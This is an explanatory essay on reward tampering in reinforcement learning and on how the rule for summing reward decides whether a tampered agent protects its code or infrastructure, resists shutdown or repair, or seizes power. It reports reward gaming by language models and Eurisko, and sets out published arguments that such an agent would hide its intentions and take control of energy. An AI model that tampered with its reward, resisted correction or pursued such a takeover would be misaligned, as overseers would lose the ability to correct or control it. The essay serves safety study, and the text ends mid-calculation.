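# How the way reward is summed over time shapes what an agent protects after reward tampering

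## What is reward tampering, and in what ways can reward be summed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score as it can. Everything the agent acts on is called its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is a mapping from states to actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for placing a mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The state includes the positions of the robot and the mugs, and the policy determines what the robot does in each state.

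Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the machinery that produces the reward the reward process. It usually consists of an implemented reward function, typically a computer program that turns information about the state into a number, and sensors that supply the information. Often it also includes a channel through which the user can correct the program. The designers have in mind an intended reward, which tracks the task they want done. The agent receives and learns to maximise the observed reward, which can differ from the intended reward.

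Reward tampering means gaining control of the process that produces the reward signal, so that reward no longer depends on the intended task. An agent that manages this can give itself the highest possible reward at every step, but it could lose that reward if someone switched it off, repaired the reward function or unplugged the computer. How much effort it would spend on preventing this depends on its summing rule, the part of its objective that combines rewards received at different times into one quantity to maximise. The value of that quantity for one history of rewards is called the return.

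### Tampering and exploiting a badly written reward

An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward hacking" for any case in which an agent gets more reward than intended through loopholes in the process that determines reward. It divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

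Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small grid-based games that researchers use to study safety problems. One of them, a boat race, illustrates gaming. The agent earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles that mark out a circuit, and the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto a single arrow tile and straight back off it, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track. On a hidden score for the intended behaviour, GPT-5-mini averaged 12.7 and the Qwen model 48.4. The reward function worked exactly as its designers wrote it, but they had written it badly, so an agent could earn reward without completing laps.

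A bug in the video game Super Mario World lets the player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves, so in principle an agent could write itself a higher score. A better scoring rule would not prevent this tampering, since the agent bypasses the rule. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that a more accurate reward function is the remedy for reward gaming, while tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

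### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two types of tampering and illustrate both with the same small grid. In the basic version, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

Reward function tampering needs a version in which the reward function itself lies within the agent's reach. Two parameters, each either +1 or −1, sit on tiles of the grid, and the reward at each step is:

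(diamond parameter × diamonds in goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in goal area)

The game has two reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and stepping on a parameter's tile flips its sign. Visiting the user's tile sets both to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with the wrong values, which reward rocks instead of diamonds, and the designers rely on the agent to visit the user and avoid the parameter tiles. A standard agent maximises the reward it will observe, instead of evaluating future outcomes with its current reward function, so its best policy is to set both parameters to +1 and gather both rocks and diamonds. A goal area holding one diamond and two rocks earns −1 per step under the intended values and 3 per step after the tampering. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran a standard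 learning agent on an earlier variant, where it could change what earned reward by pushing a word around the grid, and it quickly discovered that tampering brought more reward.

Input tampering corrupts the information that reaches the reward function but leaves the function itself unchanged. In the version of the gridworld that shows this, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four tiles, and reward depends on how many diamonds the latest view shows in the goal area. One tile on the grid adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds. An agent that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering,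 because the change stays within the range of variation that the designers intended.

Both definitions therefore depend on what the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues concede that nothing in the mathematics alone marks some tiles as "the reward function", and that the same moves on the same grid count as tampering only under that interpretation. The line between tampering and gaming is also unclear. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, yet they describe input tampering as a type of gaming in which a false input makes the reward function give the wrong reward. Another of Çağatan and Zhao's games, in which the agent is asked to water tomatoes, is a borderline case. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 against 3.4 on the hidden score, a gap consistent with exploiting the observation channel.

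The distinction between function tampering and input tampering matters less for what an agent protects than the situation both leave it in. The agent receives the maximum reward whatever happens to the task, and it depends on some machinery to keep that reward coming. After function tampering, the machinery is an altered program or the piece of computer memory that holds the reward. After input tampering, it is a set of sensors and a false scene in front of them. If the agent shares those sensors with the reward function, it has also corrupted its own view. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the motive for input tampering, since the agent may need the information. For example, the agent would have trouble noticing someone coming to remove the false scene.

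### Four ways of adding up reward

Let r₁ be the reward at the first step from now, r₂ the reward at the next, and so on. The simplest objective is the total, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) observes that this total may be unbounded for an agent with no fixed end, so any policy could be arbitrarily good or bad if the agent ran it for long enough. For example, earning 1 per step forever and earning 2 per step forever both add up to infinity. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), two classical solutions are the discounted sum, which Bellman studied in 1957 and Blackwell in 1962, and the long-run average, which Howard examined in 1960. Summing over a fixed number of steps or capping the total also keeps it finite.

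The discounted sum is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

The long-run average is

the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n as n grows without end,

which is the reward per step that the agent earns in the long run, whatever happened at the start. The average that a policy earns is also known as its gain.

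The sum over an episode of T steps is

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and it counts every reward up to step T in full and later rewards not at all.

The capped sum is

min(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, B)

and under it rewards count in full until their total reaches B, after which further reward adds nothing.

Suppose an agent receives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and then 0 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The long-run average is 0, because the total stays at 3 while the number of steps grows without limit. Summing over a five-step episode gives 3, and capping the total at 2 gives 2. The table compares this sequence with one that gives 0 for two steps and 1 at every later step.

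| Summing rule | 1, 1, 1, then 0 for ever | 0, 0, then 1 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 2.71 | 8.1 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 1 |
| Episode sum, T = 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Capped sum, B = 2 | 2 | 2 |

Discounting and averaging both give the endless stream a much higher score, while the episode sum and the capped sum score the two sequences equally. This tie depends on the episode length and the cap. An episode of ten steps would give scores of 3 and 8, and a cap of 5 would give 3 and 5.

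Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the agent's best action depends on how reward is summed. The agent picks one of three routes. The first gives a reward of 2 per step after a delay of two steps, the second gives 10 per step after five, and the third gives 11 per step after six. An agent that adds up only the first five steps gets totals of 6, 0 and 0, so it takes the first route. Discounting at 0.9 gives 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent takes the second. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward takes the third, because the extra delay doesn't affect that average. The example doesn't include a capped sum, but every route eventually passes any cap, so an agent maximising a capped sum with no deadline would be indifferent between them.

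When outcomes are partly random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over possible histories, weighted by their probability. For the capped sum, the cap applies to each history before the averaging. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a small example of why this order matters. One action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it was, another gives no reward and ends the run, and the agent must collect as much as it can without exceeding 1. If the limit applies only to the average, the agent can satisfy it by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two actions at every step. Its return is then 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 2 or more a quarter of the time, with an average of exactly 1. If the limit applies to the return itself, the agent takes one reward and ends the run.

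The capped sum is the least familiar of the four rules, but it belongs to a family of objectives that already has a theory. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study objectives that apply a function to the return before averaging. One of these functions is min(x, 0). Applied to the return minus B, it gives the capped sum minus the constant B, so it ranks policies in the same order as the capped sum. An agent with such an objective needs to keep a running total of its past reward, because the state of the environment may not show how much more reward the agent can collect before reaching the cap.

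Arguments about tampering go wrong if they confuse a limit on the reward per step with a limit on the return. Suppose reward cannot exceed 1 per step. If an agent receives 1 at every step, its plain total still grows by 1 with each step it survives. The discounted sum has a ceiling of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The agent gets slightly closer to this ceiling with each rewarded step but cannot reach it in finitely many steps. The long-run average has a ceiling of 1, which no finite run of rewards can guarantee. An episode of T steps has a ceiling of T, which the agent reaches only at the last step. Under the capped sum, the agent can reach the ceiling early. With a cap of B = 50, it does so after fifty steps with a reward of 1. So an agent that already gets the maximum reward at every step may still have a reason to act, depending on how reward is summed.

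### The standard example

One small model is enough to compare the rules for summing reward. It starts after the tampering has succeeded and describes what an agent would do next. For present systems, that success is a strong assumption. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models, after training on increasingly gameable tasks, rewrote their own reward function, but in less than one per cent of cases.

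The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while the tampered reward system is intact. At the end of each step, the system fails permanently with probability h = 0.01 (the hazard), and the reward is 0 from then on. "System" here means everything the reward depends on, including the agent itself, the altered program or sensors, the computer and its power supply. A failure might be an operator restoring the original reward function or a disk burning out, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

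The agent may first spend k steps building protection. During those steps it earns no reward, and the hazard stays at 0.01 per step. If the system survives them, the hazard drops to 0 and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after that. If the system fails before the protection is complete, the agent receives nothing. Both sequences in the table above are possible in this model. In one, an unprotected system fails after its third step, and in the other, the agent protects the system in k = 2 steps.

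Protection can mean self-preservation, which keeps the agent running and unmodified, or infrastructure protection, which keeps the reward channel, the hardware and the power supply working. The model simplifies heavily by treating the two alike, making protection perfect and giving the agent exact knowledge of the hazard. It also keeps the hazard separate from the discount factor. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that discounting can represent a process that ends with probability 1−γ at each step, but here γ is only a weight in the agent's objective, and the hazard h is a fact about its environment. The model leaves k unspecified because the largest k an agent would accept measures how much it values protection.

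## Why would an agent that has maximised its reward go on acting?

An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step still has a reason to act if it plans ahead, because someone could repair its reward system and reduce its future reward. Doug Lenat made a similar repair to Eurisko, a program he developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Yampolskiy (2014) retells Lenat's account in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. Overnight, Eurisko changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it then met its new goal by doing nothing until morning. Lenat fixed this by moving the scoring code out of Eurisko's reach, which is the kind of change that an agent protecting its future reward would try to prevent.

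*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) observes that most work on tampering is about whether agents find the exploit. Whether an agent keeps acting after finding it depends on what it can still gain.

### What can still vary

In the standard example, the expected reward at a future step is just the probability that the tampered system still works then, unless the agent is building protection. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be these probabilities, and let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the weights that the summing rule gives to the steps. The expected return is

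w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The discounted sum and the episode sum both fit this formula. The long-run average and the capped sum don't fit it exactly, but under them, too, the agent can change its return only by changing how long the reward continues and how certain it is to continue.

An unprotected system with a 1% chance of failing at each step still works at step 101 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and at step 501 with probability of about 0.007. If the agent spends its first ten steps on protection, those steps add nothing to the reward sum, but the probability that the system works stays at 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, from then on.

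The motive to go on acting disappears if nothing can interrupt the reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies environments that contain a shutdown action, after which reward is 0, and a tampering action, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the task offers. The paper shows that no single reward function, with its discounted sum as the objective, can make an agent accept correction and shutdown in every such environment. Before it tampers, the agent would lose a great deal by shutting down. Read literally, though, the definition of tampering assumes that nothing can interrupt the constant, so once the agent has tampered, all its options have the same return and it has nothing to protect.

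### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argue that a reward-maximising agent turns into one that only tries to survive. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it indicates what an ideally capable agent would do. In their version, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent weights all rewards within a fixed number of steps, m, equally and ignores later ones.

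The delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent alter its observations before they reach it. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box and an action on the world beyond it, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1.

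Their Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes that it would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91 per cent sure.

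The agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, which avoids the difficulty Everitt and colleagues raised about agents that corrupt their own view. It can also collect its reward of 1 and act on the inner environment in the same step. In this first model, though, it gains nothing by acting on that environment, because nothing can happen to the agent.

### The agent whose code the environment can rewrite

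Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal. They place its code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it, while an infinitely fast outside device runs whatever code is there. Each action now has a third part, the agent's proposed next program. At each step the environment returns the program that will actually run.

The comparison case is a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise, regardless of reward. It has the same look-ahead of m steps.

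According to Statement 6, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent under certain conditions. The main condition is that only two programs can ever run: the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. Proving this requires showing that a reward of 1 and intact code always occur together.

- If the original code is running, the reward is 1. The agent can program the box to output 1 at every step, so an agent that received less would not be acting optimally.
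- If the reward is 1, the original code is running. The only alternative is the simpleton, and the simpleton makes the reward 0.

The two agents therefore assign the same value to every step, and since they also look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

The statement assumes that reward can't exceed 1, which ensures that the box can give the agent everything it could get. Nothing can satisfy Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent in this way, because it tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It also has to survive, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, and it keeps investigating the world. The statement also assumes that the agent fully knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from an agent that has to learn, and identical behaviour in the limit, but they don't prove this.

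Ring and Orseau openly offer "statements" with "arguments" where they cannot give theorems with proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) says their arguments for the delusion box are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. The survival agent is defined by a check on the current code, but the argument for Statement 6 uses a check on the code one step earlier. This shifts the look-ahead by a single step, which hardly matters if m is large.

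An agent may also do less in order to survive. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent chooses action 0, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this sufficiently likely, it never tries action 0 again, so it would never find out if the environment stopped deleting the program.

The equivalence holds for any look-ahead, but what counts as survival depends on the look-ahead's length. With a look-ahead of five steps (m = 5), both agents ignore a threat that will arrive in ten. Protection doesn't reduce reward in this model, because the box continues to output 1 while the agent acts on the world. The standard example is less favourable to protection, since the agent receives no reward during the k steps it spends on it. An agent that adds up the next five rewards expects 4.90 without protection and 3.96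 if it spends one step on it, so it doesn't protect. With a look-ahead of 1,000 steps, the agent expects 100 without protection and 895 if it spends ten steps on it, so it does.

### Why the signal itself becomes the goal

Ring and Orseau simply give their agent a way to control its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to show that an advanced agent would look for one and then use its power to secure it. Cohen restates their six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simplified form, they are:

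1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and is likely to act rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal.
4. It can test this hypothesis against the intended one at little cost.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
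6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to tampering, as Cohen and Hutter explain in an article for The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It receives the number on the paper, which disproves the hypothesis the designers wanted it to hold.

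No experiment can rule out the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal, because whatever the designers do to tell the agent what they meant has to reach it as a signal. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, one of the hosts suggests showing the agent the paper trick during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen replies that if the designers press a button to mark them, the agent can conclude that reward equals what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. This makes the hypothesis slightly more complicated but doesn't refute it.

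The third assumption can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards would find the hypothesis that reward comes from winning far simpler than one that involves Earth and a computer simulating chess games, and it would have no reason to test the more complex hypothesis. Cohen expects this failure to be much less likely for agents that do useful work in the real world, since they need a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway.

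### Why more energy always buys more security

Once the agent tries to maximise the number that the camera sees, it has the same motive as Ring and Orseau's survivor but many more ways to act on it. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera keeps seeing a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce these risks. People need some of that energy to grow food. Under the fifth and sixth assumptions, the agent could probably take control of the energy and would probably win a contest with people over it.

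In the interview, Cohen considers an agent that can raise its chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. A person might not bother, because effort feels unpleasant. The agent has no penalty for effort unless its designers build one in, so it makes the improvement. If a failure would lose the agent a million steps of reward, the improvement is worth 0.9 of one step's reward. If only a thousand steps were at stake, it would be worth 0.0009. The agent still gains from an improvement this small if it can collect its reward while it builds defences, but not if the work makes it miss a single step's reward.

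The host asks whether the agent could hack the memory cell that stores its reward, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that it would have to do both. If it only changed the memory cell, people would notice and shut it down, and the agent could predict this.

He also points out that an agent which is almost certain of maximum reward for ever should be wary of doing things no one has done before, such as taking apart its own computer. This qualifies the claim that the agent would never stop acting. New defences carry risks, and an agent that faces a one-in-ten-billion chance of failure shouldn't build a shield with a one-in-a-billion chance of crushing the camera. It would still have reason to look for safer defences, but "more energy always helps" is a further premise that the six assumptions don't imply.

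Cohen accepts that the fourth assumption may fail for a short-sighted agent, because an experiment takes up more of the time that the agent cares about. He makes the same exception for an agent that discounts heavily, but he expects the argument to hold for one that maximises its average reward. An agent that has already tampered no longer needs the experiment, so its horizon matters only by affecting how much it values a longer and safer stream of reward. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, similarly suggests that short time horizons should make it less valuable for an AI to turn most available resources into infrastructure for some goal.

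### From tampering to power supply and spare parts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2022 argument and describes what the agent would need to control. It compares the agent to a bear that learns tricks for fish as a cub. Once the bear is fully grown and knows its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. The agent's reward is a number in a memory location on a computer. An agent that understands how reinforcement learning works may notice that every past success ended with a high number in that location, and conclude that it only needs to write that number there.

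Bengio and colleagues then consider what could end the reward. People might turn off the computer or undo the tampering, so the agent has a reason to stop them. The computer also needs electricity and replacement parts, and the agent might have to control much of the economy and of human society to secure them. Tampering too early would give the agent away, so it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. Bengio and colleagues add that, before then, it might pursue reward only to avoid suspicion.

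This argument is verbal and doesn't model how likely each threat is or what the agent would have to give up to remove it. Waiting requires the most patience of any step, because the agent forgoes reward now in return for more later. Bengio and colleagues assume that the agent maximises the sum of rewards "from now to the end of times", though earlier they describe standard training as maximising a sum that may be discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, all the rewards after the thousandth step together make up only about 0.004 per cent of the highest possible discounted sum. A takeover plan that brought reward only after that point would be worth almost nothing to the agent, unless each step lasted a very long time.

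### Would the agent accept a replacement?

The three arguments differ on what the agent protects. Ring and Orseau derive self-preservation in the narrow sense of keeping the agent's code intact, because the code is the only part of their model that can fail. They don't derive infrastructure protection, since nothing in the model can damage the delusion box or cut its power.

Even this result depends on there being only two programs. Suppose the environment could also install a third program that differs from the original but also sets the box to 1. The survival agent would resist because its original code would be gone, but the reward-maximising agent would have no reason to. In Ring and Orseau's formula, it evaluates the future by adding up the rewards that would arrive, whichever program is then choosing the actions, and the third program would keep those rewards at 1. A reward of 1 therefore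 no longer implies intact code, and the equivalence fails.

Cohen and colleagues derive that their agent would protect the physical infrastructure that delivers its reward, and keeping itself running is one way to do this. Cohen's essay describes an agent that creates a helper to gain power and guard the reward channel. If operators then turned off the original agent, the helper would still be guarding the channel to a computer that might be off. Whether reward sent to a switched-off agent should count for anything depends on the value the agent gives to its own shutdown. Cohen also expects two equally capable agents to cooperate, because shared infrastructure, such as a system that deflects comets, would protect the reward of both.

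In an earlier version of this idea, which Yampolskiy's survey credits to Yudkowsky in 2011, a machine might subdue or kill people to remove anything that could reduce its reward. Its motive is also to control the reward channel.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that their agent would stop people from switching it off and would secure electricity and spare parts. But an agent that lets someone replace its computer part by part isn't trying to preserve one particular machine. In a separate discussion of AI systems that imitate people, they suggest that the "self" an AI preserves could be a set of goals, in which case it might copy itself or create improved versions with the same goals. Such an agent could accept a successor that kept the tampered reward running, but resist a repair that restored the original reward function and left the agent's own code untouched.

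## When does such an agent prefer to keep running rather than be switched off?

An agent has a reason to resist shutdown only if its objective assigns a higher value to running than to being off. The standard example assumes this by setting the reward at 1 while the system works and 0 after it fails. With other rewards, the agent might not care about shutdown, or might even seek it.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a general result of this kind. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Its choice affects only the probability p that someone presses the button. Suppose the agent's future is worth U if the button stays unpressed and P if someone presses it. Its expected value is

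pP + (1 − p)U = U − p(U − P)

The agent does best by making p as small as it can if U is greater than P, and as large as it can if P is greater. Thornley's First Theorem gives the same result for a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximise an expected value.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that arguments like this need further assumptions to show that AI systems would resist shutdown in dangerous situations. An agent may care about people's wishes more than its own survival. A shutdown request is also evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about harm may prefer to be off. But neither consideration affects an agent that has tampered, because its reward no longer depends on what people want or what happens to them. For this agent, U and P are only sums of reward, and P depends on the number its objective assigns to being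 off.

Other survival arguments also depend on this number. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses work by Turner and colleagues, who model shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. Agents tend to avoid it because it closes off their other options, one of which will usually give more reward. A tampering agent gives itself the same reward everywhere, so having more options doesn't help it unless being off gives less. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar show that an agent that would choose shutdown will avoid it if the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. Their proof relies on a reward being worth more when collected repeatedly than when collected once, which is true of a reward of 1 but not of a reward of −1.

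### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) work out how much AIXI, the idealised agent that Ring and Orseau also started from, values being off. AIXI predicts its future by combining the predictions of many programs, some of which stop producing output. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure.

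Martin and colleagues interpret the gap as the probability that the agent dies:

probability of death at this step = 1 − (total probability of all possible next percepts)

A percept is an observation together with its reward. The agent is a rule for choosing an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, it can't act again. If its probabilities for the next percept add up to 0.99, the remaining 0.01 is its chance of dying at that step, the same as the hazard in the standard example.

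Their Theorem 5 shows that this kind of death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. The value of a policy is a sum over possible histories, in which each reward is multiplied by its weight and its probability. The steps after death are absent from this sum if death is missing probability, and add 0 to it if death is an absorbing state. The total is the same either way, so the agent behaves as if being dead gave a reward of 0 per step, even if no one chose that number.

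The next two theorems concern an agent that knows its environment exactly. Death has a value of 0. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). The proof assumes that some available action has a value other than 0, which must then be positive and so better than death. If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because every alternative is worth less than 0 (Theorem 8).

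An agent that learns about its environment can also become overconfident about its safety. It never observes its own death, so it treats every step it survives as evidence that it is safe. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that its chance of dying at each step is 0.01 and that it is 0. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the first hypothesis a probability of about 27 per cent, and after 500 steps less than 1 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to 0 even in a risky environment. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A tampering agent that learns this way would still prefer running to being off, but it would see less and less need to protect itself.

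### Three reward ranges

Suppose a tampering agent can write any reward within its allowed range. At the standard hazard of 0.01, an unprotected system lasts 100 steps on average. In this version, when the system fails, the agent is off and receives a reward of 0 from then on.

| Reward range | Reward the agent writes | Expected total if it keeps running | Total if it is off from now on | What it prefers |
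|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | running |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| −1 to −0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 0 | being off |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected totals for running would be 50.3, 0 and −5.0, so the preferences would be the same.

Martin and colleagues say that moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst outcome into the best, but this isn't quite true for an agent that can get a reward of 0, and Theorem 8 requires rewards to be strictly negative. The tampering agent in the second row gets exactly 0. Martin and colleagues leave out cases where every action is worth 0, because the agent then has no interesting decision to make. The case still matters to people trying to switch the agent off, because it has no motive either to resist or to cooperate, and what it does depends on how its program breaks ties.

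After tampering, whether an agent prefers to keep running depends only on the highest reward in its range. An agent with a reward range of −1 to 1 might average −0.5 on its task and prefer to be off. Once it can set its reward to 1 at every step, it prefers to keep running. Designers therefore can't use the rewards an agent earned before tampering to predict whether it will prefer to be switched off afterward.

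An agent that does not resist shutdown may still resist a repair in which operators restore its original reward function and leave it running, because it would go back to receiving the task's reward. Suppose that reward is −0.5 per step. An agent that writes itself a reward of 0 per step would not mind being off but would resist the repair. An agent that writes −0.1 would also resist the repair, although it would prefer being off to running with either reward. A negative reward range can therefore remove the motive for self-preservation while the agent still has a reason to protect its altered reward program for as long as it runs.

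### Why adding a constant can change the agent's choice

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change how policies rank if every history has the same length. If T steps remain, adding c to each reward adds cT to the return of every policy. *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, a university exercise sheet, has students prove a version of this result for a task with a fixed number of steps. If the agent can end the history early, T depends on its choices, and the constant favours either longer or shorter histories.

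For example, suppose that in one history the agent receives a reward of 1 at each of three steps and is then switched off, while in another it receives 0.2 at each of ten steps. The totals are 3 and 2, so the agent prefers the short history. Adding 1 to each reward received while running changes the totals to 6 and 12, so the agent prefers the long history. Subtracting 1 from each original reward instead gives 0 and −8, so it prefers the short one.

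Adding the constant doesn't change which history the agent prefers if it also applies to the steps when the agent is off. Over ten steps, adding 1 to each step gives 13 for the short history and 12 for the long one, so the difference is still 1. If death is an explicit state, a designer can add the constant to that state's reward too. If death is represented as missing probability, its value is always 0, so the designer can't. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the preference in either case, because 0 stays 0.

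The constant also makes no difference to an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to behave this way in a gridworld with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. The agents choose at random between the available run lengths and collect as many coins as they can within each. A tampering agent with such preferences would give itself the highest reward but have no motive to keep running longer to receive it. Thorstad objects that the training makes agents less useful. In one example, the agent keeps choosing at random between runs of two and five steps, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer one.

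With averages, the result depends on what the agent divides by. The long-run average also counts the steps when the agent is off, so earning 1 per step for 100 steps and then staying off gives an average of 0, while earning 1 per step forever gives 1. The value function that Martin and colleagues use likewise divides by the total weight of all future steps, including those after the agent's death.

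Dividing total reward by the number of steps lived gives an average of 1 for both histories. If the agent writes −0.1 instead, both average −0.1. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the average of every history by the same amount, and an agent that always gets its maximum reward has no preference about how long it runs.

This indifference disappears if the average includes rewards from before the tampering. An agent that averaged 0.4 over its first 100 steps can raise its lifetime average to 0.7 by running another 100 steps at a reward of 1, and closer to 1 by running longer. If it expected a repair that would lower its reward for a long time, it might prefer to be switched off before its average fell.

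### Does missing probability mean death?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the gap in AIXI's probabilities represents death. No algorithm can reliably filter out programs that stop producing output, so AIXI's mixture includes them. When one of them stops, it has failed to predict what comes next, but the agent may still observe something. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the gap tends to match a real chance of death. In a forum post, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth adds that the mathematics of AIXI doesn't require the agent to believe the world literally is one of these programs.

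They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues. It could belong to any continuation, and a cautious agent values each policy by assuming it belongs to the worst one. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so every policy has the same value as it would if the missing probability meant death.

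The two interpretations can give different results when 0 is not a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Each time the agent chooses action 2, it has a 1/2 probability of getting a reward of 2. Otherwise, the environment stops and gives no reward. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ.

Always choosing the safe action is worth

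1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent that always chooses the risky action receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on. If stopping means death, this policy is worth

2 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 × 1/8 + … = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

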